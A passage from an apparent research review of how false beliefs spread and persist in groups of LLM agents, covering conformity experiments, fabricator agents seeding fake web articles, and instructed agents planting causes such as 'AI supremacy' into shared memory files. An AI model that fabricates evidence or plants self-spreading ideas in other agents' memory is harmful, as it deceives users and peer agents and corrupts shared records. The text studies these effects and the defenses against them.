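Another experiment suggests that the instruction is not the whole explanation. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told models which of two opinions each member of a group held and asked which one they supported. The prompt had no rule or incentive to follow the majority. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fit one curve:

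$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here *P* is the probability of choosing the first opinion, and *m* is the share of the group that holds it minus the share that holds the other. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its preference for the first opinion. This is the same S-curve in different notation, since the right-hand side equals σ(2β(*m* + *h*)). *P* is 0.5 when *m* = −*h*, so a model with *h* = 0.2 has an even chance of choosing the first opinion when only 40 percent of the group holds it. A model's preference for an opinion therefore works much like a lower threshold for adopting it. These were matters of opinion, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and a model may follow the majority more or less easily on a question of fact.

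### Plausibility, source and disposition

The less plausible a claim was, the more peers an agent needed before taking it up. The table gives the thresholds that Banerjee and Moghaddas report for two models, Mistral-7B on claims about temperatures and Qwen2.5-3B on claims about the length of the next morning's drive into Boston.

| Plausibility | Temperature claim | Peers needed (Mistral) | Commute claim | Peers needed (Qwen) |
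|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 22°C | 2.1 | 35 minutes | 3.3 |
| Borderline | 35°C | 5.2 | 3 hours | 3.6 |
| Implausible | 45°C | 9.9 | 6 hours | 7.1 |

How the peers were described also mattered. Qwen adopted a plausible temperature when 3 peers endorsed it if they were "professional meteorologists", but it took 9.4 if they were "people known for spreading rumors". Mistral did not adopt a plausible temperature even when ten rumor-spreaders endorsed it.

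Instructions about the agent's own disposition made the largest difference. Agents told to be highly trusting adopted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement. Agents told to be highly skeptical never adopted a claim, however many peers endorsed it. A milder instruction to be cautious and require very strong agreement had the same effect, even when all ten peers agreed. An engineer can therefore make an agent nearly immune to its peers' claims with a sentence or two, though it may also reject true ones.

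Plausibility, source and disposition have nearly additive effects. Banerjee and Moghaddas combined three levels of plausibility, three kinds of source and three dispositions, which gave 27 thresholds. They then predicted each threshold by adding one adjustment for plausibility, one for the source and one for the disposition to the overall average. This explained 92 percent of the variation for Qwen on temperatures, 91 percent for Qwen on commutes and 80 percent for Mistral. An expert source can therefore make up for an implausible claim.

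In a related analysis, they arranged the 27 thresholds in three rows, one for each level of plausibility, and subtracted each row's average. A single pattern accounted for 98 percent of the remaining variation, so a change of source or disposition that raised the threshold for one claim raised it in nearly the same proportion for the others. Three rows can contain at most three independent patterns, which makes the high percentage less surprising. Extreme dispositions may also have produced much of the agreement, since an agent that rejects everything has the same threshold in every row.

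Banerjee and Moghaddas call this single dimension "coherence", meaning how well the claim fits what the model already accepts. They tested it by adding a sentence of background to the prompt. When that sentence described a heat wave with temperatures around 40°C, the model needed considerably more peers before it adopted a forecast of 22°C. With Mistral, changing only the sentence about the source's past reliability moved a threshold by as much as 8.9 peers. Coherence is a reasonable description of these results, although the experiments measured only the model's behavior, not what happens inside it.

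If one number per claim is enough, it will be much easier to predict which false claims spread. But the evidence comes from two small, older models that answered in one word, without working through the question first. The claims concerned only weather and traffic. Peers who did not endorse a claim stayed silent, whereas in a working group some might object.

### Conformity to a wrong majority

In the standard experiment on conformity in people, conducted in 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched another in length. Everyone else in the room was working with him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers who faced three of these helpers gave wrong answers 33.3 percent of the time, and adding more helpers made little difference.

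Bellina and colleagues ran a version of this on 12 openly available models that can read images. The models compared lines, colors or numbers of dots and answered A or B. For each model, the experimenters kept only images that it always judged correctly when alone. They then added wrong replies from supposed earlier participants, such as "I think the answer is B".

Every model made more errors as the number of wrong replies grew. A few of the larger ones leveled off after three or four, as people do, but most kept getting worse up to ten, and some ended up wrong nearly every time. This happened even on the color task, the easiest of the three. *Trust the Eye or the Crowd* also found that models, including GPT-4o mini, often adopted a group's wrong answer despite correct visual evidence.

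The effect was much weaker when some peers disagreed. In a test of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, errors dropped markedly when a fifth of the peers' replies were correct, and the effect almost disappeared when half were. A closed group of agents that all repeat the same claim is therefore much riskier than one with even a few dissenters.

Harder images produced more conformity. The models' confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect, so an agent that is sure of an answer when alone may still conform in a group. Most models also conformed more after reading that other participants would see their answers. Psychologists would attribute this in people to a wish to fit in, but a model may simply have learned from human writing that people who answer in public tend to agree.

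Some of the other results are hard to explain as careful weighing of evidence. Bellina and colleagues assigned the model and its invented peers to groups named only by a letter. Conformity was higher when the letters matched, although the letters had no bearing on who was good at comparing colors. Labeling each peer's reply "right here" instead of a few meters away also increased conformity, by nearly 30 percent in some models, even though the peers had no actual location.

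These were fairly small models, with at most 34 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model had to supply the missing word in ten sentences, one of which began "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly".

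Each model filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then had to choose from four words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often. The table shows how much more often the models chose that word when ten participants had picked it.

| Word the group picked instead of the model's favorite | Average rise |
|---|---|
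| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

The strongest models do conform, but only toward answers that are at least somewhat plausible. For words the models often wrote themselves, a single participant produced a rise of 22 points, and going from five participants to ten added little. With ten participants, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

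The 49 points are not an error rate, because several words can complete a sentence about soup equally well, and a model does no harm by switching between them. The partly similar words are more worrying, because the models had never chosen those words freely and using them changed the meaning.

Banerjee and Moghaddas, by contrast, found that enough peers could get an agent to accept even an implausible temperature. One possible explanation for the difference is that better models are harder to mislead. Another is that a model can tell when a word doesn't fit a sentence but cannot check tomorrow's weather. If the second explanation is right, strong models will remain vulnerable to claims they cannot check.

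Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could move a strong model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this. The idea would fit how a note can drift from "the save failed" to "saving does not work" to "the database is read-only", since each version is close to the one before.

### The Mandela effect

In the experiments described so far, the peers gave only their answers. Real agents also give reasons and may leave notes that outlast the conversation. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) examined both in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. They called the result the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, although he died in 2013.

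Researchers tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then read a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer and invented evidence for it. In one version, these agents had no particular roles. In another, one proposed the wrong answer, one added false details, one claimed that everyone agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before agreeing.

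The experimenters also tested whether the false answer lasted. They condensed the conversation into a short summary of beliefs, gave the summary to the model in a new session and asked the question again. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for six of the models. The last column is for conversations without roles.

| Model | Alone | After a conversation | After a conversation with roles | Later, from a summary |
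|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5 | 28.7 | 45.9 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.6 | 70.3 | 99.7 | 88.0 |

All 13 models made more mistakes right after the conversation. On general knowledge questions, they were wrong only 9.4 percent of the time when they answered alone, but a conversation without roles overturned 48 percent of their correct answers. The largest model in the Qwen3 family was slightly more vulnerable than the smallest.

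Whether the mistake lasted depended on the model. GPT-5 recovered completely when it had only the summary, while Llama 3.1-8B did even worse than during the conversation. Xu and colleagues also report results from summaries of the conversations with roles, but some of those figures contradict each other. For GPT-5, they report an error rate of 39.3 percent but also say that only 1.7 percent of its correct answers had changed. The second figure implies an error rate of at most 19 percent, even if GPT-5 kept every mistake it made alone.

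Adding agents made the false answer more convincing only up to a point. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single agent without a role overturned about 37 percent of correct answers, and seven overturned about 56 percent, after which the effect leveled off. With roles, the effect peaked at six agents, and in groups of nine or more, the models made fewer mistakes than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think such a large, well-coordinated group looked suspicious. They may be right, but a group of nine also has a different mix of roles from a group of six, which could have caused the change.

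Two kinds of instruction helped models keep their correct answers. In conversations with roles, the share of GPT-4o's correct answers that were overturned fell from 56 percent to 17 percent when the model was told to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and to justify any change. It fell to 25 percent when the model was told to examine how the conversation was meant to persuade it.

Further training also made a model more skeptical of false stories, but skepticism is a useful defense only if the agent can still accept a correction. After training on examples of resisting false stories, Llama 3.1-8B gave up 18 percent of its correct answers in conversations with roles, down from 99.5 percent. But when the other agents supported the right answer, it went wrong on 38.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Adding examples in which the other agents were right reduced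 this to 1.1 percent, while the share lost to false stories rose only to 21.5 percent.

### What passes between agents instead of symptoms

When mass psychogenic illness spreads by line of sight, information is hard to separate from fear, and fear's effects on the body, such as a pounding heart, can seem to confirm the threat. An AI agent can get only the information from its peers. Even if many of them report that a database is read-only, the agent has no bodily reaction that could make the report feel true.

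Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, built a simulated crowd that comes closer to the human case. A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played each agent. About every three seconds, the software described in words what that agent could see and hear nearby. The model scored how pleasant the agent's mood was and how aroused the agent was, then chose a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving. The software included these scores in the next prompt. An agent counted as alarmed when its mood was unpleasant and its arousal was above 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1.

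In one experiment, 26 agents stood along a narrow lane, and four at one end started in a panic. The others were alarmed in 60 percent of their updates when they could perceive everything their neighbors did, but in only 9 percent when they could perceive no expressions, so alarm passed from agent to agent. The table shows the results when agents could perceive only one kind of signal.

| Signal agents could perceive | Share of updates alarmed | Share alarmed while perceiving an alarm signal |
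|---|---|---|
| Voices | 48% | 78% |
| Gestures | 31% | 80% |
| Movement | 17% | – |
| Faces | 16% | 60% |

Voices spread the most alarm mainly because they reached more agents. Agents could see faces and gestures from the same distance, so comparing those two is more informative. In the reasons they gave, the models usually took a fearful face as a sign that another person was afraid, and shielding or pointing as a sign of danger nearby. These reasons may not be what produced the response, but if they are accurate, agents reacted most strongly to a signal they took as a claim about the world.

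The alarm traveled down the lane at about one meter per second. Of the agents within 12 meters of the first four, 97 percent were alarmed at some point, compared with 15 percent in the farthest stretch. This pattern resembles line-of-sight spread, but it depends on the simulator, which let agents see only eight meters. Agents that share a file have no such limit. Their nearest equivalent to line of sight is access to the same text, and twenty of them can read the same false note within seconds.

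Durupinar also found no sign that alarm had to come from several sources to spread. In a simulated evacuation, a model that required a critical mass of alarmed agents fit the results no better than one in which each exposure added to the risk separately. This seems to conflict with the threshold in the adoption curve. Repeated small changes in mood may build up in a way that a single yes-or-no answer does not, or agents may need less support to accept a possible danger than a weather forecast. Nobody has compared the two directly.

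The choice of model made a large difference. In 20 runs with GPT-4o-mini, none of the other agents in the lane became alarmed. But the four agents meant to start the panic showed signs of alarm in only 3 percent of their updates, compared with 98 percent with Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to react to.

Personality mattered far more among the agents than it does in human outbreaks, where no known trait reliably predicts who falls ill. In an evacuation with an ambiguous alarm and nobody panicking at the start, agents were alarmed in 30 percent of updates when the crowd had low scores for neuroticism, and in 92 percent when it had high scores. Personality probably matters more for agents because it is part of their instructions, so a model told that it is anxious is being asked to act that way.

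Durupinar does not take the results as evidence that agents feel emotions. The arousal was a number, and it influenced the next response because the software wrote it back into the prompt with an instruction to take it into account. Most working agents have no such score, but engineers could create something similar by accident, for example by keeping an "alert level" in every agent's context and letting the agents raise it.

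## How a false belief spreads and persists in a closed group of agents

Once an agent accepts a false claim, it can pass the claim to other agents through its messages and files. How far the claim spreads depends on which agents read that output and what else they read.

### What makes a group closed

A group of agents is closed if its members mostly read one another's output, share a memory, and get little evidence from outside. A boarding school is closed because its pupils can't leave, but agents with full internet access can still form a closed group if they never use it.

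A group can also be closed on one question and open on another. The twenty agents repairing a program may test every code change, which gives them plenty of outside evidence about bugs. But if they all avoid saving records because the database is marked read-only in the shared notes, they get no outside evidence about whether it really is read-only.

### Infection and complex contagion

The simplest model treats a belief like an infection. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects. For agents, it is the average number of others each believer convinces. If this number is above 1, the belief spreads until no agents are left to convince, and if it is below 1, the belief dies out.

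Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applied this model to six agents that answered 1,317 factual questions and exchanged their answers over five rounds. He estimated a reproduction number of 1.08 for false claims and found that errors grew by a factor of 1.34. A value of 1.08 is barely enough for a claim to keep spreading. The number of new believers would take about nine generations to double, and a group of six would run out of agents to convince before then. The estimate rose to 1.21 in networks where a few agents had most of the links.

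In an infection model, each contact has its own chance of passing the belief on. If one believing neighbor convinces an agent with probability *q*, then *k* believing neighbors convince it with probability

$$P(k) = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.2, this gives 20 percent for one neighbor, 36 percent for two and 49 percent for three. Each additional neighbor adds less than the one before.

In complex contagion, a belief needs reinforcement from several contacts to spread. One believing neighbor has almost no effect on an agent, and most of the increase in its chance of adopting the belief comes with the second or third. The S-shaped adoption curve for a single agent shows this pattern. If real groups follow it, a believer that reaches many agents may convince none of them unless other believers reach them too.

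### An example with 30 agents

Suppose 30 agents have four neighbors each, and neighbors read each other's output. Two neighboring agents hold a false belief. Each of the other agents adopts it once at least 30% of its neighbors hold it. One neighbor out of four is only 25%, so an agent needs two believing neighbors to adopt the belief.

In the first arrangement, the agents are numbered from 1 to 30 and form a ring, and each reads the two nearest agents on each side. Agents 1 and 2 are the believers. Agent 3 reads agents 1, 2, 4 and 5, so it has two believing neighbors and adopts the belief. Agent 4 reads only one believer at first, but it reads two once agent 3 has adopted the belief. The same thing happens in the other direction, starting with agent 30. The belief gains two agents per round and reaches all 30 after 14 rounds.

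When each agent instead has four neighbors chosen at random, the belief can spread only if some other agent neighbors both believers. The believers are linked to each other, so each has three links left among the remaining 28 agents. Each of those agents has about a 3 in 28 chance of being linked to any particular believer, so the expected number linked to both is (3/28)² × 28 ≈ 0.32. In about 70 percent of these networks, no agent neighbors both believers and the belief does not spread.

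The table compares this with an infection so contagious that one believing neighbor is always enough.

| Rule for adopting the belief | Ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| One believing neighbor is enough | Everyone in 7 rounds | Everyone in about 4 rounds |
| At least 3 in 10 neighbors must believe | Everyone in 14 rounds | Usually stops at once |

In complex contagion, an agent adopts a belief only after hearing it from several others. Random links hinder this kind of spread because they scatter the believers' influence across agents that each hear the belief from only one source. The same links speed up an infection, which can reach a distant part of the network through a single contact.

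If all 30 agents read one another, the two believers are only 2 of each nonbeliever's 29 neighbors, or about 7%, and again nobody else adopts the belief. But this assumes that agents notice how many of their peers have not endorsed the claim. A shared file of notes contains the claim and perhaps two endorsements, but no record of the 28 agents that never mentioned it.

### Clustered and random networks

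Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with simulated groups of 30 agents. At each step, the software counted how many of an undecided agent's neighbors believed the claim, converted the count to a number out of ten, and asked the model whether it would adopt the claim. Adoption therefore depended on the model's probabilities instead of the sharp threshold in the example.

Each agent had six neighbors on average, and about 12 percent of the agents believed the claim at the start. Two agents that shared a neighbor were also neighbors of each other about 60 percent of the time in the clustered networks, compared with 20 percent in the random ones. The table shows the share of agents that believed the claim at the end, averaged over 100 runs for each kind of network.

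| Model and claim | Clustered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The belief spread further on clustered networks than on random ones in all three cases, as the theory of complex contagion predicts, but the results of single runs overlapped a great deal. For Qwen on temperatures, if one run of each type were picked at random, the belief would have spread further in the clustered run only about 68 percent of the time.

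Banerjee and Moghaddas also chose claims whose outcome was uncertain, such as a forecast of 36°C. The pattern of links matters mainly for claims like these, because a much more plausible claim would take over either kind of network and a much less plausible one would fail in both.

Chance also affects whether these claims spread. In another set of runs, Banerjee and Moghaddas varied only the plausibility of the claim. The probability that more than half the group accepted it fell steeply from near 1 to near 0 as the claim became less plausible. The drop came at around 34°C for Mistral and at around four hours for Qwen's commute claims. Near the drop, the same claim in the same conditions sometimes spread through the group and sometimes died out, with few results in between, so even someone who knew the model, the network and the claim could not have predicted the outcome.

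### Why a consensus can outlast its cause

A threshold also helps explain why a belief can be hard to remove. In the example with 30 agents, suppose that agents also drop the belief when fewer than 3 in 10 of their neighbors hold it. A group in which nobody believes the claim will stay that way, and so will a group in which everybody does, because all ten of each agent's neighbors then hold the belief. Both groups follow the same rules, so whether a group believes the claim depends on its history. This dependence is called hysteresis.

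Banerjee and Moghaddas let agents abandon a claim as well as adopt it. They told an agent that it currently believed the claim, told it how many of its ten peers still did, and asked it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They made some agents permanent believers, raised their share of the group in steps from 0 to 40 percent, and then lowered it back to 0.

As permanent believers were added to the group, less plausible claims needed many of these believers before they took over. The whole group still believed the claim even after all the permanent believers had been removed. This difference between adding and removing believers can be measured as the area between the two curves on a graph. For Qwen, the area was 0.067 for a plausible temperature, 0.096 for a borderline one and 0.252 for an implausible one.

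Implausible claims had a larger gap because they were much harder to establish, not because agents held on to them more firmly. The consensus survived completely at every level of plausibility. For Mistral, the gap for a plausible claim was zero, since the group adopted the claim almost at once without much pressure.

The setup made the belief likely to persist. Each agent read in its prompt that it already believed the claim and, once everyone agreed, that all ten of its peers did too. Nobody checked the weather in Boston, and one thermometer reading might have ended the consensus, so the result applies to a completely closed group.

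### False claims on a simulated web

Real agents can usually look things up. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six agents a small simulated web that the agents could search and add to. The researchers instructed one agent in each group, the fabricator, to promote a false claim. The other five, which they called honest, had no instructions to favor it.

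The researchers invented 540 claims. Each added a nonexistent thing to a larger category, such as a new member to a pop group. Some were ordinary and others were impossible. Before the fabricator started, the web contained only genuine pages on related subjects, and none mentioned the invented thing.

In each of ten rounds, an agent searched the web and saw the top three results, along with messages from its neighbors and its own private notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. It also sent its neighbors a short message and rewrote its notes. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

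The table covers six of the ten models. It shows how often each model accepted the claims when asked alone, without any sources, and how many honest agents accepted them at the end, averaged over three patterns of links between agents.

| Model | Alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
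| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Across all ten models and three patterns of links, acceptance ranged from 33.7 to 96.0 percent. Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since an agent that finds an article about a new wristband, and nothing that contradicts it, has some reason to think the wristband exists. But the four Qwen models also accepted 82 percent of the impossible claims.

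The false beliefs also affected later work. When Yu and colleagues asked the agents to recommend three items from the category, the invented one appeared in 16 percent of answers from Claude Sonnet 5, 36 percent from GPT-5.5 and 76 percent from Qwen3-32B. Yu and colleagues cite a similar case outside the laboratory. In a 2026 investigation, paid services posted many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

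In the main experiment, the fabricator ran on the same model as its audience. When Yu and colleagues instead used the small model Qwen3-8B as the fabricator on a sample of 100 claims, acceptance by Claude Opus 5 fell from 47 to 10 percent, and acceptance by GPT-5.5 fell from 52 to 31 percent, probably because a weaker model writes less convincing articles. The strong models' high acceptance rates in the main experiment may therefore partly reflect their skill at writing convincing false articles.

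For most models, the pattern of links made little difference to the final result, unlike in the simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas. Further tests with Qwen3-8B suggest why. The table shows how many honest agents accepted the claim when they had only some of their sources of information.

| Information available | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Private notes only | 6.6% |
| Messages only | 27.5% |
| Messages and notes | 29.8% |
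| Web search only | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Web search accounted for most of the spread, and it reached every agent regardless of which other agents it was linked to. In another test, Qwen3-8B accepted 88 percent of the claims when just one of ten search results was a fabricated article. This is closer to infection than to complex contagion, because a single exposure was usually enough. Models may accept a bare claim only after several peers endorse it, but may need just one article if it gives details and reasons.

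These results also mean that much of the apparent spread came from a shared cause, such as five agents each reading and believing the same article, rather than from agents convincing one another.

### From message to memory to evidence

A belief can still reinforce itself if agents publish what they have come to accept. Yu and colleagues observed this in one agent, running on GPT-5.5, with the claim that the electronics company Xiaomi had released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022.

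In the first round, the agent's search returned the fabricator's article about the Rowan and two genuine pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. The agent answered that it was uncertain because "independent evidence is insufficient", and recorded this doubt in its notes. In the second round, a neighbor sent it a message accepting the claim based on an article about the Rowan. The agent searched again, and all three results were about the Rowan. The fabricator had written one, and two other agents had written the rest. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

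The agent was right to want independent evidence. The two new articles in its second search came from agents that had been exposed to the fabricator's claim in the first round, so the articles only appeared to be independent. They had also pushed the genuine pages out of the top three results.

On average, this loop had little effect. Acceptance by Qwen3-8B was 83.1 percent when honest agents could not publish and 84.4 percent when they could. But Qwen3-8B usually accepts a claim after one article, so few agents remain who could be convinced by more articles. The loop might matter more for a cautious model like GPT-5.5, but Yu and colleagues did not run this test on it.

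The researchers also tested whether agents would keep accepting the claim without its source. They stopped the fabricator after round 4 and let the honest agents continue to round 10. Acceptance persisted. For both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it changed by at most 0.8 percentage points between round 5 and round 10 at each level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active added at most 2.6 points.

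The fabricator's articles were still on the web, though, the agents kept their notes, and no new information contradicted the claim. The experiment therefore can't show whether the belief persisted because the agents were attached to it or because they kept finding the same articles. The articles were probably more important, since notes alone had so little effect in the earlier test. Both models were also small, and five rounds is a short time.

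An idea saved in a file can reach an agent even after its context has been cleared. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that persuade agents to pass them on. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread a cause such as whale welfare. The researchers had refined these instructions over many generations to make them spread well. The instructed agent could only send messages, but the others could write to memory files that would outlast their contexts. Some Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause and recorded a whale project in those files.

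The idea spread much less easily when the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to pass it on to the rest. Often the second agent did not spread it further. An agent that has been persuaded of something is not necessarily good at persuading others, especially if it lacks the first agent's carefully designed instructions for spreading the idea. Harmful ideas also spread less than harmless ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now.

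An ordinary mistake like the one about the database can spread even though it contains no instructions to repeat it. It concerns the agents' own task, so an agent has a practical reason to write it down and mention it to others.

### A thousand agents that agreed without instruction

A group can also reach a consensus when no agent is promoting a particular view. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents a choice between two meaningless labels, such as "k" and "z". Half the agents started with each label. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others and their current choices, and asked which label it wanted to support. The agents were not asked to agree, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

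With 50 agents, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first label followed the same S-curve as in the later work on conformity, but with no preference for either label (*h* = 0).

If the first label has a lead of *m*, its average lead after every agent has chosen again will be tanh(β*m*), where β is the strength of the pull toward the majority. When *m* is small, this is close to β*m*, so a lead of 2 percentage points becomes a lead of about 2β points. Chance leads die away if β is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1, so β works much like a reproduction number.

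Complete agreement requires a stronger pull. Even in a unanimous group, each agent chooses the other label with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of *N* agents, about *N*e^(−2β) do so each round. This number is below one only if β is greater than (ln *N*)/2, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which complete agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The evidence for very large groups is thin because they ran only one complete simulation with 1,000 agents, using GPT-4 Turbo, and inferred Claude's result from its β.

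Researchers disagree about what causes the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception: models have trouble spotting a narrow majority in a long list. When 75 percent of the list favored one option, models followed the majority at every group size. De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer, and attributed the limit to the social setting and the prompt. Both findings could be right, because a model that can count a list when asked may not do so when asked for its opinion. If the perception account is correct, the limit protects large groups only while opinion is evenly split, and would not stop a false belief that three quarters of the group already held.

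No label was correct in this experiment, so the agents did not come to believe anything false. De Marzo describes the result as only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). But the experiment does show that a chance lead of a few votes can bring a thousand agents to agree, so their agreement can be worthless as evidence.

### Chains in which errors declined

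Agents can also correct one another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

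This is weaker evidence against the idea that errors build up than it looks, because later agents in each chain both had earlier answers to improve on and ran on different models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 went first in every chain and LLaMA-3-70B went last in every three-agent chain. LLaMA's average over all its answers matches the average for the last position to six decimal places. LLaMA might have written better-supported answers than GPT-5.3 regardless of what it had read.

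Jamshidi and colleagues ran a separate test that helps to settle this by varying the order of the models. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.417 in first position, the same as a single agent working alone. It therefore scored about 0.08 to 0.09 better when it had earlier answers to work from, which is more than half of the total fall. Most of the rest seems to come from ending the chain with LLaMA.

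Even the improvement from reading earlier answers may not be due entirely to other agents, since the score fell to 0.371 when a model revised its own answer alone.

Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked how individual claims changed from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35 percent of them, weakened 19 percent and deleted 11 percent. They passed on 21 percent with the error intact and made 7 percent worse. Deleting a claim lowers the score without adding a true one, and agents sometimes removed or distorted correct claims as well. Factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

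So the fall came partly from real correction, partly from a change of model and partly from the loss of content. It still counts against any theory in which errors always grow as they pass between agents.

Jamshidi's own study of six agents found the opposite, with errors growing by a third. The reason may be that a chain runs in only one direction, while in the six-agent network an agent's mistake could come back to it in a neighbor's answer and look like independent support. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different questions and measures.

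The chains also dealt with textbook subjects, where agents can check claims against what they learned in training. That knowledge does not fully protect them, since the Qwen models in the study by Yu and colleagues accepted 72 percent of the false claims about mathematics. Those models faced a fabricator that never gave up, whereas no agent in the chains was trying to defend a mistake.

### Persistence in agents and in people

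Many human outbreaks, perhaps most, end within days. *Outbreak of Mass Sociogenic Illness in a School Feeding Program* lists rapid recovery among their frequent features. According to *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors*, the symptoms of an anxiety outbreak typically clear within 24 hours, while those of a motor outbreak develop over weeks to months and then gradually fade. The tic outbreak in Le Roy lasted from August 2011 to January 2012.

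False beliefs did not fade in a comparable way in the experiments with agents. The simulated groups of Banerjee and Moghaddas still agreed completely after all the pressure was gone, and acceptance barely changed after Yu and colleagues withdrew the fabricator. These results do not establish that false beliefs last longer in agents than in people, because the experiments measured time in steps or rounds, which a computer can complete in minutes, and the agents had no time apart from one another.

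The comparison is also between a belief in agents and symptoms in people. Fear subsides and breathing returns to normal, which helps end an outbreak even if nobody changes their mind. The rumor of a poison at Warren County High School, which outlasted most of the illness, is a better match for a lasting belief among agents.

Agents can recover from a false belief faster than a person can, because a belief that exists only in an agent's context disappears when the session ends. But if an agent writes the belief in a shared file, the note is as clear after a year as on the first day. How long a false belief lasts among agents therefore depends heavily on which text the engineers keep.

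## Authority among agents

Three kinds of authority usually occur together in a human outbreak. A teacher who tells a class to leave the room has rank, because pupils have to obey her. A doctor who suspects poison has a reputation for expertise. An evacuation is an official response, and it can convince people who never heard from the teacher or the doctor. Engineers can give an agent any one of these kinds of authority without the others.

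Agents differ in rank, since a coordinator assigns the work and the others receive its messages as instructions. Expertise exists at least as a label in a prompt. In the weather experiments by Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents needed far fewer endorsements from meteorologists than from rumor-spreaders. Official responses also have a counterpart among agents. If the coordinator in the database example pauses all saving, an agent that never read the false note may still infer that something is wrong with the database.

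The effect of rank is hard to study because a coordinator's output usually goes to every other agent. Its mistakes may spread because agents defer to it, or just because they all read it.

### Errors that enter at the coordinator

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how a single false statement spread in six widely used software frameworks for running groups of agents. The groups had three or four members, and some included a reviewer. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five frameworks every agent did, and in the sixth the average was 89 percent.

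Their model treats the group as a network in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first one's output. The probability that agent *i* is using the false statement at step *t* is *s*ᵢ(*t*), and it changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

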